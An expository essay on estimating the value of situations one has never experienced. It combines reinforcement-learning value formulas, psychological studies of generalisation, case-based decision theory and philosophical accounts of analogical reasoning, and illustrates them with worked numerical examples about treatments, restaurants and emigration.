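# Judging the value of unexperienced states by analogy with experienced ones

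## Valuing a state one has never been in

People, other animals and learning machines often have to judge how good or bad a situation would be before they have been in it. They can only do this by comparing it in some way with situations they already know. Psychologists treat this as a case of generalisation, which Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) define in *Unifying Principles of Generalization* as applying earlier experience to unfamiliar situations.

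An untried dish at a familiar restaurant is an easy case to judge, and a diner who guesses wrong finds out at the first bite. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who has eaten many excellent dishes there can reasonably expect the new one to be excellent too. The diner may also know the ingredients. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, a 2018 review, describes a brain-imaging study in which people chose between foods such as tea-jelly and pea-mousse. They knew each component but had never tasted the two together, so they had to imagine the mixture from memories of its parts. Chimpanzees can apparently do something similar. In *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* (2020), they anticipated how good new mixes of known tastes would be,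 in a test that ruled out slow trial-and-error learning.

Death is hard to value by analogy because nobody making the judgement has experienced it, and the dead cannot describe it. People can compare it with deaths they have witnessed, their own illnesses, and states in which awareness stops, most often dreamless sleep. They disagree about whether any of these resembles death in the respects that matter.

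Most cases lie somewhere between the two. Strictly speaking, almost every situation is new. Schulz (2019) quotes Gershman and Daw's observation that "precisely the same situation may never be encountered twice". The possible positions in the board game Go far outnumber the atoms in the known universe, as Wu and colleagues note, so no player can have tried more than a tiny fraction of them.

### State, reward and value

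Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from trial and error, has exact terms for this problem. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, described by the features that affect what happens next. A *reward* is a number for how good or bad the present step is, negative if the step is bad. In a computer program, the designer chooses these numbers. For a person, they represent pleasure, suffering and whatever else makes a moment go well or badly, and the theory does not include a way to measure them.

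The *value* of a state counts the present reward together with everything that can be expected to follow. In the form that Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, call the infinite-horizon discounted model, it is

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, r₀ is the reward received in that state, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards one, two and three steps later. E is the expected value, the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full size.

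γ has several interpretations. It can express a preference for sooner over later, like an interest rate. It can be the probability of living another step, in which case a later reward counts for less because the learner may not be there to receive it. Or it can be a technical device that keeps an infinite sum finite, as Kaelbling and colleagues mention, and makes learning less noisy, as Jensen (2023) adds in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. On the survival interpretation, the sum stops when the learner dies, which amounts to entering zero for everything after death. That zero is a convention of the formula rather than a value anyone learned from experience.

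Because the same sum starts again at the next state, value splits into two parts:

V(s) = r(s) + γ × E[V(s′)]

Here r(s) is the reward for being in state s, and s′ is the next state. Suppose a patient can have a month of painful treatment, with a reward of −10, and then be healthy, with a reward of +2 every month. If she goes untreated, her reward is −1 every month. With γ = 0.9, a monthly reward that continues forever is worth ten times its monthly amount, so health has a value of 20 and the untreated condition −10. The table also includes a treatment that is just as painful but cures nothing.

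| State | Reward this month | Discounted value of what follows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful treatment that cures | −10 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 8 |
| Equally painful treatment that fails | −10 | 0.9 × −10 = −9 | −19 |
| No treatment | −1 | 0.9 × −10 = −9 | −10 |

The two treatments feel identical, but their values differ by 27. A patient who judged one by her memory of the other would be right about the pain but badly wrong about the value. An analogy between states must therefore match both what the state is like and what it leads to, and it can get one right without the other.

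Outcomes are rarely certain, so the value of a choice depends on the expected value of the next state. If the treatment cures four patients in five, that expected value is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−10) = 14, and the value of the treatment falls from 8 to 2.6. With certain cure, treatment is better than no treatment only if the discount factor γ is above 0.75. Someone with a lower γ, who discounts the future more steeply, is better off staying ill by her own valuation.

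A state's value also depends on how the learner will behave afterwards. Jensen illustrates this with a small grid in which the reward is −100 for falling off a cliff, 50 for reaching a goal and −1 for every other step. Squares along the cliff edge have low value for an agent that moves at random, even close to the goal, because it often falls, but they have high value for an agent that follows the best route.

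### Why a record of visited states is silent about new ones

The simplest learning programs keep a table with one entry per state. Each entry is a *value estimate*, the learner's current guess at the value of that state. After every visit the program adjusts the entry by a rule called temporal-difference learning:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − old V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the value estimated from the visit and the current entry, and α is the fraction of that difference to correct. Suppose the entry for the curative treatment starts at 0, the entry for health is already correct at 20, and α is 0.5. One visit moves the treatment entry to 0.5 × (−10 + 18) = 4, a second moves it to 6, and further visits bring it ever closer to 8.

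The rule never updates the value of a state the learner has never entered. The table still holds a number for that state because the programmer had to enter one at the start, and in the algorithms that Kaelbling and colleagues set out, the starting values can be arbitrary. The learner's history is equally compatible with 0, 50 or −50, so the number is a default that reflects no knowledge of the state. The proofs that such methods reach the correct values don't apply here, since they assume that the learner keeps updating every state indefinitely. In Jensen's grid, an agent that always took the most promising step ended with good estimates along its usual path but had not learned the value of distant squares that it seldom or never visited.

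A learner that keeps its values in a table can still compute the value of a state it has never entered if it already knows the rewards and the chances of moving from each state to the next. But that knowledge has to cover the new state, which leaves open how the learner got it.

Models of human choice also include default values. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), people chose among pictures that paid out money, some new and some already familiar by sight. The model that best fitted their choices gave new pictures an average starting value of 0.41 pounds and familiar ones 0.37. A small bonus for novelty can be useful because it leads the learner to try things it would otherwise pass over, but the bonus does not depend on any evidence about the particular picture.

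Gershman and Niv propose a starting value that does draw on evidence, namely the record of other options in the same setting. Suppose a learner has tried an option C times and it has paid off R times. Their estimate of its chance of paying off is

(R + ρb) / (C + ρ)

where b is the typical success rate of options in that setting and ρ (rho) measures how tightly individual options cluster around it. For an untried option R and C are both zero, and the estimate is b. If b is 0.7 and ρ is 5, the option starts at 0.7 and drops to about 0.58 after one failure. With ρ at 20 the same failure lowers it only to about 0.67, because the other options now count for more. When the learner does not know b, it has to work that out from the other options too.

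To test the idea, Gershman and Niv had 14 Princeton undergraduates play farmers on six planets. On each of 60 trials per planet, a player saw a crop, rated on a slider how likely it was to turn a profit, and then saw whether it did. Ratings for crops a player had not seen before rose steadily with the average success of earlier crops on that planet. Two other models, one that starts every crop at zero and one that gives every new crop the same bonus, cannot produce this rise and predicted the ratings less well than the model built on b. The players also distinguished between crops on the same planet, since they picked the better of two 68 per cent of the time.

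The sample is small, and the experimenters told the players beforehand that planets differed in fertility, so that many crops would tend to do well on some of them. The players therefore knew that one crop's success was relevant to another's. The experiment is good evidence that people use such a regularity once they know about it, but much weaker evidence about how they would decide, unaided, that two states belong together.

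### The argument from analogy

The inference from a known state to a new one is an old pattern of reasoning with a standard vocabulary. The *source* is the experienced state from which the comparison starts, and the *target* is the unexperienced state to which it applies. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of explaining an electric circuit by a plumbing system, where the plumbing is the source and the circuit the target. Stripped down, the argument runs as follows:

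1. The source has features P and outcome Q.
2. The target has features P.
3. Therefore the target probably has outcome Q.

In the dish example, P is "comes from this kitchen" and Q is "is excellent". If we judge death by analogy with dreamless sleep, P might be "involves no awareness" and Q "is not bad for the one who is in it".

An argument from experienced states to an unexperienced one is not deductively valid, because its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true. A kitchen that has made many excellent dishes can still make a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that it is not unreasonable to think other planets have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. A planet could share all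 of these features with the Earth and still have no life.

Adding the premise that everything with features P has outcome Q would make the argument valid. Aristotle analysed arguments from example in this way. To show that Athens would do wrong to fight its neighbour Thebes, he began with the harm Thebes had suffered by fighting its own neighbours, drew the general rule that war between neighbours is an evil, and applied the rule to Athens. Only the last step is deductive. The rule rests on a single war, so adding it as a premise does not reduce the uncertainty. The players in the farming experiment had a weaker premise of this kind, about what tends to happen on a fertile planet, and they relied on the experimenters' word for it.

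Without such a premise, the form of the argument does not guarantee even weak support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to be found in groups, because the shared logical rules have no bearing on grouping. A usable argument from analogy therefore needs some reason to think that P bears on Q, and accounts of how people value unexperienced states differ over what that reason can be.

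On one view, resemblance to a known state is enough to judge the value of a new one, because similar states tend to have similar values, and the closer the resemblance, the more the known state should count. On a stricter view, value carries over only when the two states share the relations or causes that produced the outcome in the known one, however alike or unlike they otherwise look. The most sceptical view holds that some experiences cannot be valued in advance at all, because a person can learn what they are like only by undergoing them.

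## The view that similar states have similar values

Anyone who judges the value of a new state by its resemblance to known ones assumes that a small change in a state usually makes only a small difference to how good it is, as when a cook adds slightly more salt to a familiar soup. An environment with this property is called *smooth*.

Without smoothness, a learner would have far too much to learn. If ten features describe a state and each can take ten levels, there are ten billion possible states, and a learner that entered a new one every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. With a separate table entry for each state, it would have to start again whenever a single feature took a new level. If each experience also counts for nearby states, the learner can make a reasonable guess about a new state's value after visiting a few states near it.

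For an animal, a wrong first try can be fatal. The psychologist Shepard (1993), in *Perceptual-Cognitive Universals as Reflections of the World*, argues that natural selection should therefore favour animals born with knowledge of some general facts about the world. One such fact is that things of the same basic kind tend to resemble each other and to have the same important consequences. Apples differ in colour and size, but they are all edible. An animal can't see the genetic makeup that determines whether a strange plant is food or poison, but plants with a similar makeup usually look similar.

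Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, measured how much it helps people when similar options have similar values. Their 129 participants searched for points among 64 options, with 20 choices in each round. The options were squares on a grid in one task and striped patches that differed in tilt and number of stripes in the other. Half the participants had smooth environments, where neighbouring options gave similar numbers of points, and half had rougher ones, where neighbours were less similar but the average was the same. The extra smoothness would not have helped someone who treated each option separately, but participants in the smooth environments scored higher by about half a standard deviation.

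### Shepard's law of generalisation

Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed a formula for how far learners extend what they have learned. A learner has been trained to respond to one stimulus and now meets another. The probability that it responds in the same way is roughly

g(d) = e^(−μd)

Here d is the psychological distance between the two stimuli and μ (mu) sets how quickly the response fades. The curve is called a *generalisation gradient*. The decay is exponential, so each extra unit of distance reduces the probability by the same proportion. With μ = 1, the probability is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3.

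Psychological distance can differ considerably from physical distance. Red and blue lie near opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people perceive them as more similar than red and green. To measure psychological distance, researchers record how often a response learned for one stimulus carries over to each of the others. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, then maps the stimuli as points, placing those that often share a response close together.

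Although the responses determine the distances, the method requires only that responses become less common as distance grows. It leaves the shape of the decline open, so the law isn't true by definition. The method also has little room for adjustment. A flat map of fifteen colours, for instance, has only 30 coordinates with which to fit 105 pairs. Shepard found that exponential curves fitted both pigeons' responses to coloured lights and human data on the similarity of colours, with a single adjustable number for each curve. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that honeybees also followed the law when they generalised about how far and in what direction a place lay from a landmark, in a test that took its distance scales from theory.

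Shepard also had an explanation for the shape of the curve. Suppose an animal eats a berry and finds it good. The berry belongs to a kind whose members occupy a region of psychological space. Everything in the region is good to eat, but the animal doesn't know where the region begins or ends.

If berries differ along only one dimension and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere inside a region 4 units wide, another berry 1 unit away falls in the region with probability 3/4. If the region is 2 units wide, the probability is 1/2, and if it is 1 unit wide or less, the probability is zero. For a region of width s and berries a distance d apart, the probability is 1 − d/s as long as s is greater than d.

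The animal has to average this over all possible widths. Suppose that before the first berry it gives width s a probability density of μe^(−μs), which assumes as little as possible beyond an average width of 1/μ. A wide region is more likely than a narrow one to include whichever berry the animal happened to eat, so the density after that meal is proportional to s × e^(−μs). The average is then

g(d) = ∫ μ²s e^(−μs) (1 − d/s) ds = e^(−μd)

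where the integral runs from d to infinity. The result is exactly the exponential curve. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, add that other reasonable assumptions about width give approximately the same curve.

On this account, generalising is different from failing to notice a difference. A pigeon that pecks at a slightly different colour may see that the colour has changed, but it pecks because the new colour may still belong to the kind that brings food.

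How much further examples change the calculation depends on how they were chosen. Wu and colleagues' review of generalisation describes a rule for examples deliberately picked from inside the region, as when a parent teaches a word. After n such examples, a region of width s that contains them all has a likelihood of 1/sⁿ. One example favours a region 2 units wide over one 4 units wide by two to one, and three examples favour it by eight to one. By this rule, someone who has had several very similar good experiences has less reason to expect a state outside their range to be good than someone who has had only one.

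### Averaging known values by similarity

Shepard's law concerns outcomes that a stimulus either has or lacks, such as being edible. To estimate how good a new state is, a learner can use the same curve to weight the values of the states it knows:

estimate = (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each V is the stored value of a known state, and each w is that state's weight. A function that turns distance into weight is called a *kernel*. Suppose a learner knows three states and uses the kernel w = e^(−distance).

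| Known state | Stored value | Distance from the new state | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 6.07 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.368 | 1.47 |
| C | −6 | 3 | 0.050 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.024 | 7.24 |

The estimate is 7.24 / 1.024, or about 7.1. State A accounts for most of it, and the bad experience in state C hardly counts because C is so far away.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast the weights fall with distance. If they fall twice as fast, it rises to 8.3, because A dominates even more. If they fall at a fifth of the original rate, it drops to 4.0. If they don't fall at all, the three states count equally and the estimate is 2.7. The experiences are the same in every case, so the learner needs some other reason to prefer one rate to another. It also needs a way to measure distance, since any two states are alike in some respect.

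An average also doesn't show how reliable it is. Suppose the new state were 10 units further from all three known states, making their values much weaker evidence of its own. Every weight would shrink by the same factor, which would cancel out, so the estimate would still be 7.1.

### Estimates that come with an uncertainty

*Gaussian process regression* is a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each estimate. The learner starts with a range of possible value functions, each of which assigns a value to every state. A kernel specifies how strongly the values of any two states are correlated. The learner discards the functions that don't fit its experience. Its estimate for a new state is the average of the values that the remaining functions assign to it, and its uncertainty is how widely those values vary.

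A common choice of kernel is

k(d) = e^(−d²/2λ²)

where λ (lambda) is the distance over which experience carries. This curve is flatter near zero than Shepard's and falls more steeply further out, but it expresses the same idea.

With a single known state the method is easy to work through. Suppose the learner has measured that state's value exactly as 10. For states it knows nothing about, it expects a value of 0, give or take 10. The estimate for a state at distance d is then 10 × k(d), and its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 10 × √(1 − k(d)²). With λ = 1 this gives:

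| Distance from the known state | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

At distance 3, the learner's estimate is close to the default of 0, and its standard deviation is almost as large as it was at the start, so the estimate means very little.

When several states are known, the estimate is again a sum of their values weighted by similarity. The weights also depend on how similar the known states are to each other, so two nearly identical experiences count for little more than one. Other kernels express different expectations about the environment. Wu and colleagues' review mentions kernels for values that rise in a straight line, values that repeat in cycles, and states linked in a network.

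People's choices in the search experiment with grids and striped patches fitted this method better than a model that learned about each option separately. Near the end of each task, participants also judged ten options they had not tried. Wu and colleagues could predict these judgements using a Gaussian process model fitted to the same people's choices. Participants were also less confident about options for which the model's estimates were more uncertain. People tried uncertain options, which can be worth trying for the information they bring, but they did so less with the striped patches than on the grid. They seemed to know how uncertain they were about the patches but to use that knowledge less when choosing.

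### Options that share a setting

Gershman and Niv's model treats options as similar when they share a setting, as two dishes from the same kitchen do even if they look and taste quite different. The estimate for an untried option starts at b, the typical success rate in its setting. The option's own results then move the estimate, but only slowly when ρ is high, because a high ρ means that options in that setting tend to be alike.

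In a restaurant where b is 0.8, one bad meal lowers the estimate for a new dish to 0.67 if ρ is 5, but only to 0.76 if ρ is 20. The estimate falls less when ρ is higher because a bad meal is more likely to be an accident in a kitchen with consistent standards.

Temporal-difference learning, the rule that corrects a stored value by a fraction of the prediction error, can produce the same numbers if the learner starts each option at b and uses a correction fraction of 1/(C + ρ + 1), where C is the number of times it has already tried the option. With ρ at 5, the first fraction is 1/6, and 0.8 − 0.8/6 is again 0.67. The starting value was arbitrary in a simple table, but here the correct one is the average success rate the learner should expect in that setting.

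A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant has to estimate b as well. Suppose the kitchen is either good, with b = 0.8, or poor, with b = 0.3, and both seem equally likely. The diner's estimate for any dish is then 0.55. If three different dishes all turn out well, the probability that the kitchen is good rises to 95 per cent and the estimate for a fourth, untasted dish rises to 0.77. If all three are bad, the estimate falls to 0.31.

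Gershman and Niv's first experiment, in which students rated crops on imaginary planets, supported this model over two simpler ones. The researchers also considered treating the planet as another feature of each crop, whose value is added to the crop's own. A new crop would then have only the planet's share of the value, so its rating could not exceed the planet's average. The students rated new crops higher than that. But they were also optimistic about new crops in general, so the additive account might still fit if each crop started with a positive value of its own.

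In a second experiment, 15 Princeton undergraduates chose between two crops on 12 planets, with 100 trials on each. One was a reference crop that they knew paid off half the time. The other changed every 9 to 19 trials. Every changing crop paid off 75 per cent of the time on fertile planets and 25 per cent on infertile ones.

Students chose a new crop more often the first time they saw it when earlier crops on that planet had done better. They also became quicker to pass over bad crops as they gained experience of an infertile planet. The model predicted both effects, although it overestimated how often students would choose bad crops. Students also stayed somewhat optimistic about new crops. They chose them in more than 40 per cent of cases even where earlier crops had succeeded only 20 per cent of the time and the reference crop was clearly the better choice.

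This test favoured the model because all the changing crops on a planet had the same chance of success, so knowing the planet was enough to predict how a new crop would do. Real settings are seldom that informative, and a learner has to discover how informative they are.

Gershman and Niv use their model to explain why animals sometimes seek new things and sometimes avoid them. Rats have crossed an electrified grid to reach something new, yet rats offered familiar food in an unfamiliar container may go two or three days without eating. In the model, an animal estimates how good a new thing will be from how good its surroundings have been, so it approaches the new thing if they have mostly been good and keeps away if they have mostly been bad.

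Some older findings fit this explanation. Animals that have received electric shocks are less willing to approach new things, and laboratory rats are generally bolder than wild ones, which have probably met more dangers. But the rat comparison is weak evidence, since laboratory rats have also been bred differently. The two experiments with students test the model more directly because the researchers controlled what the students had experienced.

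A simple generalisation gradient implies a weaker response when a rewarded stimulus changes, but Gershman and Niv's model predicts that the response will stay strong if nearly everything in the setting has been rewarding. They acknowledge that a similarity-based model could make the same predictions with a suitable measure of similarity. That measure would have to count being found in the same place as a similarity.

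### Decisions from past cases

Economists have developed a theory of choice that relies on similarity throughout. In Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, a person remembers past cases, each made up of a problem, an act and a result. Faced with a new problem p, the person scores each available act a as follows:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum covers every remembered case in which the person chose act a. In each case, q is the past problem, r is the result, s(p, q) is how similar q is to the present problem p, and u(r) is the utility of the result, a number for how good it was. The person chooses the act with the highest score.

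Suppose someone is choosing lunch in an unfamiliar café. She has ordered soup in three cafés, each with a similarity of 0.5 to this one, and got a utility of 4 each time. She has ordered curry once, in a café with a similarity of 0.9, and got a utility of 6. Soup scores 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6 and curry scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she orders soup. The curry was better and came from a café more like this one, but soup scores higher because the formula adds up results and she has ordered soup more often. The theory also has a version that averages over cases, in which curry scores 6 and soup scores 4.

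An act that she has never tried has no cases to add up, so its score is zero. It ranks below any act with a positive score and above any with a negative one. Zero therefore works as an *aspiration level*, the result she is willing to settle for. *Case-Based Optimization* concludes that someone whose usual choice meets that level will not experiment with the alternatives, and may never find the best act even if the same problem keeps coming up.

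Untried acts get a value of zero by default, like the starting entries in a table of values, regardless of how good they would be. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore extend the theory so that the results of similar acts count too. If the café also serves a stew that she has never ordered, her experience with soup can raise the stew's score. The extended theory can distinguish between untried acts.

The main rival is *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It requires a list of every way the world might turn out, the probability of each, and the result each act would then have. These possibilities are called states of the world, and they differ from the states a learner moves through. To evaluate an act, a person multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products.

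Case-based theory doesn't require a list of possibilities or their probabilities. It suits problems where the person can't easily construct these, according to the publisher's summary of Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*. In expected utility theory, the person judges every act against the same set of possibilities, whose probabilities add up to one. In the basic case-based theory, the person judges each act by its own set of past cases, and the similarities of those cases to the current problem need not add up to any particular number.

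Gilboa and Schmeidler open their book with a passage from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "from causes which appear similar we expect similar effects". They argue that reasoning by analogy is more basic than reasoning by rules or probabilities, and that the other two derive from it. They think people combine all three, and they don't claim that their theory is more realistic than its rivals in general.

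The similarity function remains the difficult part. According to the earlier version of *Case-Based Decision Theory*, an observer can work out a person's similarity function from her preferences, just as economists work out utilities. That would show which cases she treats as alike, but not whether she is right to do so. The accuracy of the café-goer's estimate depends on how well she judges which cafés are alike.

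### When similar states differ in value

All these methods work well only where states that the learner places close together have similar values. A limit on how fast value can change with distance makes this condition precise. Suppose value never changes by more than 5 per unit of distance. In the example with three known states, state A has a value of 10 and is 0.5 away, so the new state's value must be between 7.5 and 12.5. State B has a value of 4 and is 1 away, so the new state's value must also be between −1 and 9. Together, A and B narrow the range to between 7.5 and 9, and state C leaves it unchanged. The weighted average of 7.1 falls just below that range because the lower values of B and C pull it down.

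Without such a limit, the known values don't restrict the new one. The learner can look for sudden changes in value among states it has experienced, but it has to assume that no such change separates those states from the new one.

The two painful treatments described earlier show what happens when the assumption is wrong. They feel the same, but one cures the patient and has a value of 8, while the other fails and has a value of −19. A patient who has had only the effective treatment, and who measures distance by how treatments feel, would put the two at a distance of zero. She would therefore give the useless treatment a value of 8, which is 27 too high. If she used Gaussian process regression, she would make the same mistake with almost no uncertainty, because the uncertainty depends on the same measure of distance. Having the effective treatment again would make her even more confident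 in the wrong value for the useless one.

If she had experienced both equally often, her average would be −5.5, which is wrong for both. Statisticians call this kind of error *bias*. It comes from the method, so collecting more cases of the same sort doesn't remove it. A learner can often reduce bias by giving weight only to very close states, but its estimates then rest on fewer cases and are less reliable. Narrowing the range doesn't help the patient, because by her measure there is no distance between the two treatments. She would need to measure distance by something other than how the treatments feel.

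Shepard and Kannappan simulated a milder version of the problem with a small neural network. It had to learn which 5 of 20 stimuli, arranged in a line like musical notes, led to a reward. When the five were next to each other, the network soon distinguished them sharply from the rest. When they were scattered among the unrewarded ones, it learned more slowly, because what it learned about each stimulus spread to neighbours with the opposite outcome.

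Repeated experience can improve the measure of distance. In another simulation, the network learned ten responses in turn, with the same five adjacent stimuli rewarded each time. When it then learned a new response to one of the five, that response spread less across the boundaries of the group. This adjustment was much slower than learning the responses, and it required training with stimuli on both sides of each boundary. A learner that has never entered a state has no such experience from which to learn that a boundary separates that state from the ones it knows.

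## The view that only shared relations or causes carry value over

A patient who judges treatments by how they feel needs a better measure of similarity, but she can't tell from the feelings which measure to use. Every learner who relies on resemblance has this problem, because any two things are alike in countless respects and differ in countless others. On the stricter view, resemblance gives no reason to expect anything until someone has specified which respects matter to the outcome.

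The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this objection in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). People who call two things similar have selected certain properties and weighted them, and both choices can change quickly with the context. Three months abroad may seem a lot like emigration to someone packing a suitcase, but more like a long holiday to someone filling in a tax return.

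The physicist Satosi Watanabe gave the objection a mathematical form. He treated every possible group of things as defining a property that its members share. Three things, say a stay abroad, emigration and a tooth extraction, can form eight groups, including the empty one. Any two of them, whether the stay and emigration or the stay and the extraction, appear together in exactly two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so if all properties count equally, everything is equally similar to everything else. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

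People don't think emigrating is much like having a tooth out, because they give some properties more weight than others. Those weights can't come from counting shared properties. Natural selection may have given us good weights for comparing colours and tastes, as Shepard's theory suggests, but it is unlikely to have given us any for comparing emigration with other experiences.

### What made the stay enjoyable

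Suppose someone loved a three-month stay abroad and now wonders whether to emigrate to the same country, where she would have the same streets, food and weather. She rates the stay at +8 a month, with ordinary life at home counting as 0. If she carries that figure over unchanged and uses the earlier discount factor of 0.9 a month, emigration is worth ten times the monthly figure, or 80.

The stricter view requires her to work out what produced the enjoyment and then check whether each cause would still operate. Suppose her list looks like this:

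| Cause of enjoyment | Share of the +8 | After emigrating |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3 | Lasts about six months |
| A fixed return date, so she gave up nothing at home | 2 | Gone |
| No job to find | 1 | Gone |
| Mild weather and evenings outdoors | 2 | Remains |

The weather contributes 2 a month indefinitely, which is worth 20. Novelty contributes 3 a month for six months, which is worth about 14 after discounting. The part of the stay's value that carries over is therefore 34, less than half the first estimate.

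She may find it hard to fill in the second column. Novelty, the return date and freedom from work all came together, so she can't tell from one stay how much each contributed. If her enjoyment had dipped by the third month, that would suggest novelty mattered. She would learn more from working abroad for a while. Adding up the shares also assumes that the causes work independently, but she may have enjoyed the strangeness of the place partly because she knew she was going home.

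### Hesse's two kinds of relation

The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced terms for this kind of check in 1966. She set out an analogy as a table with a column for the source and a column for the target. *Horizontal relations* are the similarities and differences between the columns, such as mild weather in both. *Vertical relations* hold within a column, such as mild weather leading to pleasant evenings. The first estimate of 80 used only horizontal relations.

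According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable scientific analogy. First, the two cases must share observable properties. Second, the vertical relations, which connect properties within a case, must be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Third, the target must not have been shown to lack an essential property or cause of the source. For example, physicists learned a good deal about heat by treating it as a fluid, but the analogy failed the third condition when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved as it flows.

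That condition can rule out too much. Emigration has no return date, so if the return date was essential to the stay, the whole comparison fails. But the lack of a return date doesn't affect whether she would enjoy the weather. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion she wants to draw, so she has to test each conclusion separately.

The causal condition also excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity he studied in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too. He knew that this attraction accompanied the other twelve properties in the laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between them. The shared properties still gave him a good enough reason to propose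 an experiment.

### Gentner's structure-mapping

In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Her theory, called *structure-mapping*, separates simple features of one thing, such as "is mild", from relations between things, such as "is farther from home than". A *higher-order relation* connects other relations, as when one event causes another.

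Gentner's principle of *systematicity* is that a fact is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system of relations that also fits the target. Suppose the traveller remembers that her local café was blue, and that warm evenings drew people outdoors, where she met neighbours whose company made her happy. The café's colour is an isolated fact, but the others form a chain, so if evenings are warm where she plans to settle, structure-mapping would lead her to expect company too.

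The original theory rates an analogy only by the form of its relations, which can give the wrong answer. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and probably more favourable to life, but present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely because both are freezing. By the principle of systematicity, the analogy therefore supports life on present-day Mars more strongly than life on ancient Mars, even though the cold they share makes life harder.

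The same can happen with emigration. If the traveller enjoyed her stay less because she spoke the language badly, a second country where she also spoke the language badly would match the source more closely than one where she spoke it well, but she would probably be less happy there. She therefore needs to know whether each shared relation helped or hindered her enjoyment.

Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard developed a theory that gives some weight to the purpose of a comparison as well as to its structure, so a person's goals help determine which similarities matter. But the person still has to know what is relevant to her goal.

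### Bartha's test of the connection

The philosopher Paul Bartha begins with the vertical relations, and his test has two parts. The first is a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome. The second is the *potential for generalisation*, which requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target and no known critical difference that would block it. A difference is critical only if it affects something the connection depends on.

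A case from geometry shows how this works. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? For a rectangle with sides a and b,

area = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²

For a rectangle with sides a and b, a fixed perimeter fixes a + b, so the area is largest when a = b, because two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. In a box with sides x, y and z, a fixed surface area fixes the sum of xy, yz and zx. The product of those three numbers is the square of the volume, so the volume is largest when all the sides are equal. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but none of the differences affects the step from a fixed sum to a largest product.

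The traveller can test her own conclusions in the same way. Mild weather made her happy because she spent her evenings outdoors. If she could find only night shifts abroad, equally mild weather would no longer make her happy in this way. Living in a different district might make no difference.

Bartha's connections can be correlations as well as causes, so Franklin's argument can pass his test. But Bartha's general defence of analogy is meant to establish only that a conclusion is plausible enough to investigate. The traveller learns from the test which parts of her enjoyment might carry over, but she still needs other evidence to quantify them.

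### Norton's local facts

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. He points out that even requiring a causal connection would not have prevented some famous mistakes. The moon's dark depressions look like seas, and such basins on Earth are causally connected with water, but the moon's are dry. Sound and water waves need a medium, so physicists wrongly inferred that light waves need one too. Norton argues that each time philosophers add conditions to exclude bad analogies, they leave new gaps that people have to fill by judgement.

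He proposes that a particular fact about the cases, which he calls the *fact of analogy*, justifies each good analogy. For example, Galileo inferred in 1610 that the moon has mountains after seeing bright points appear in the dark part, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and eventually joined the bright part, just as sunrise on Earth lights mountain peaks before the plains. Galileo used the distance between the edge and the points when they first appeared to calculate that the highest mountains rose about four miles.

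This inference relied on straight rays of sunlight casting shadows on the moon as they do on Earth. Once Galileo had accepted that, he needed only geometry, not the moon's resemblance to Earth. He could equally have compared the moon to a head turning in lantern light, where the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of the face. The risky step came earlier, when he concluded that the dark patches were shadows.

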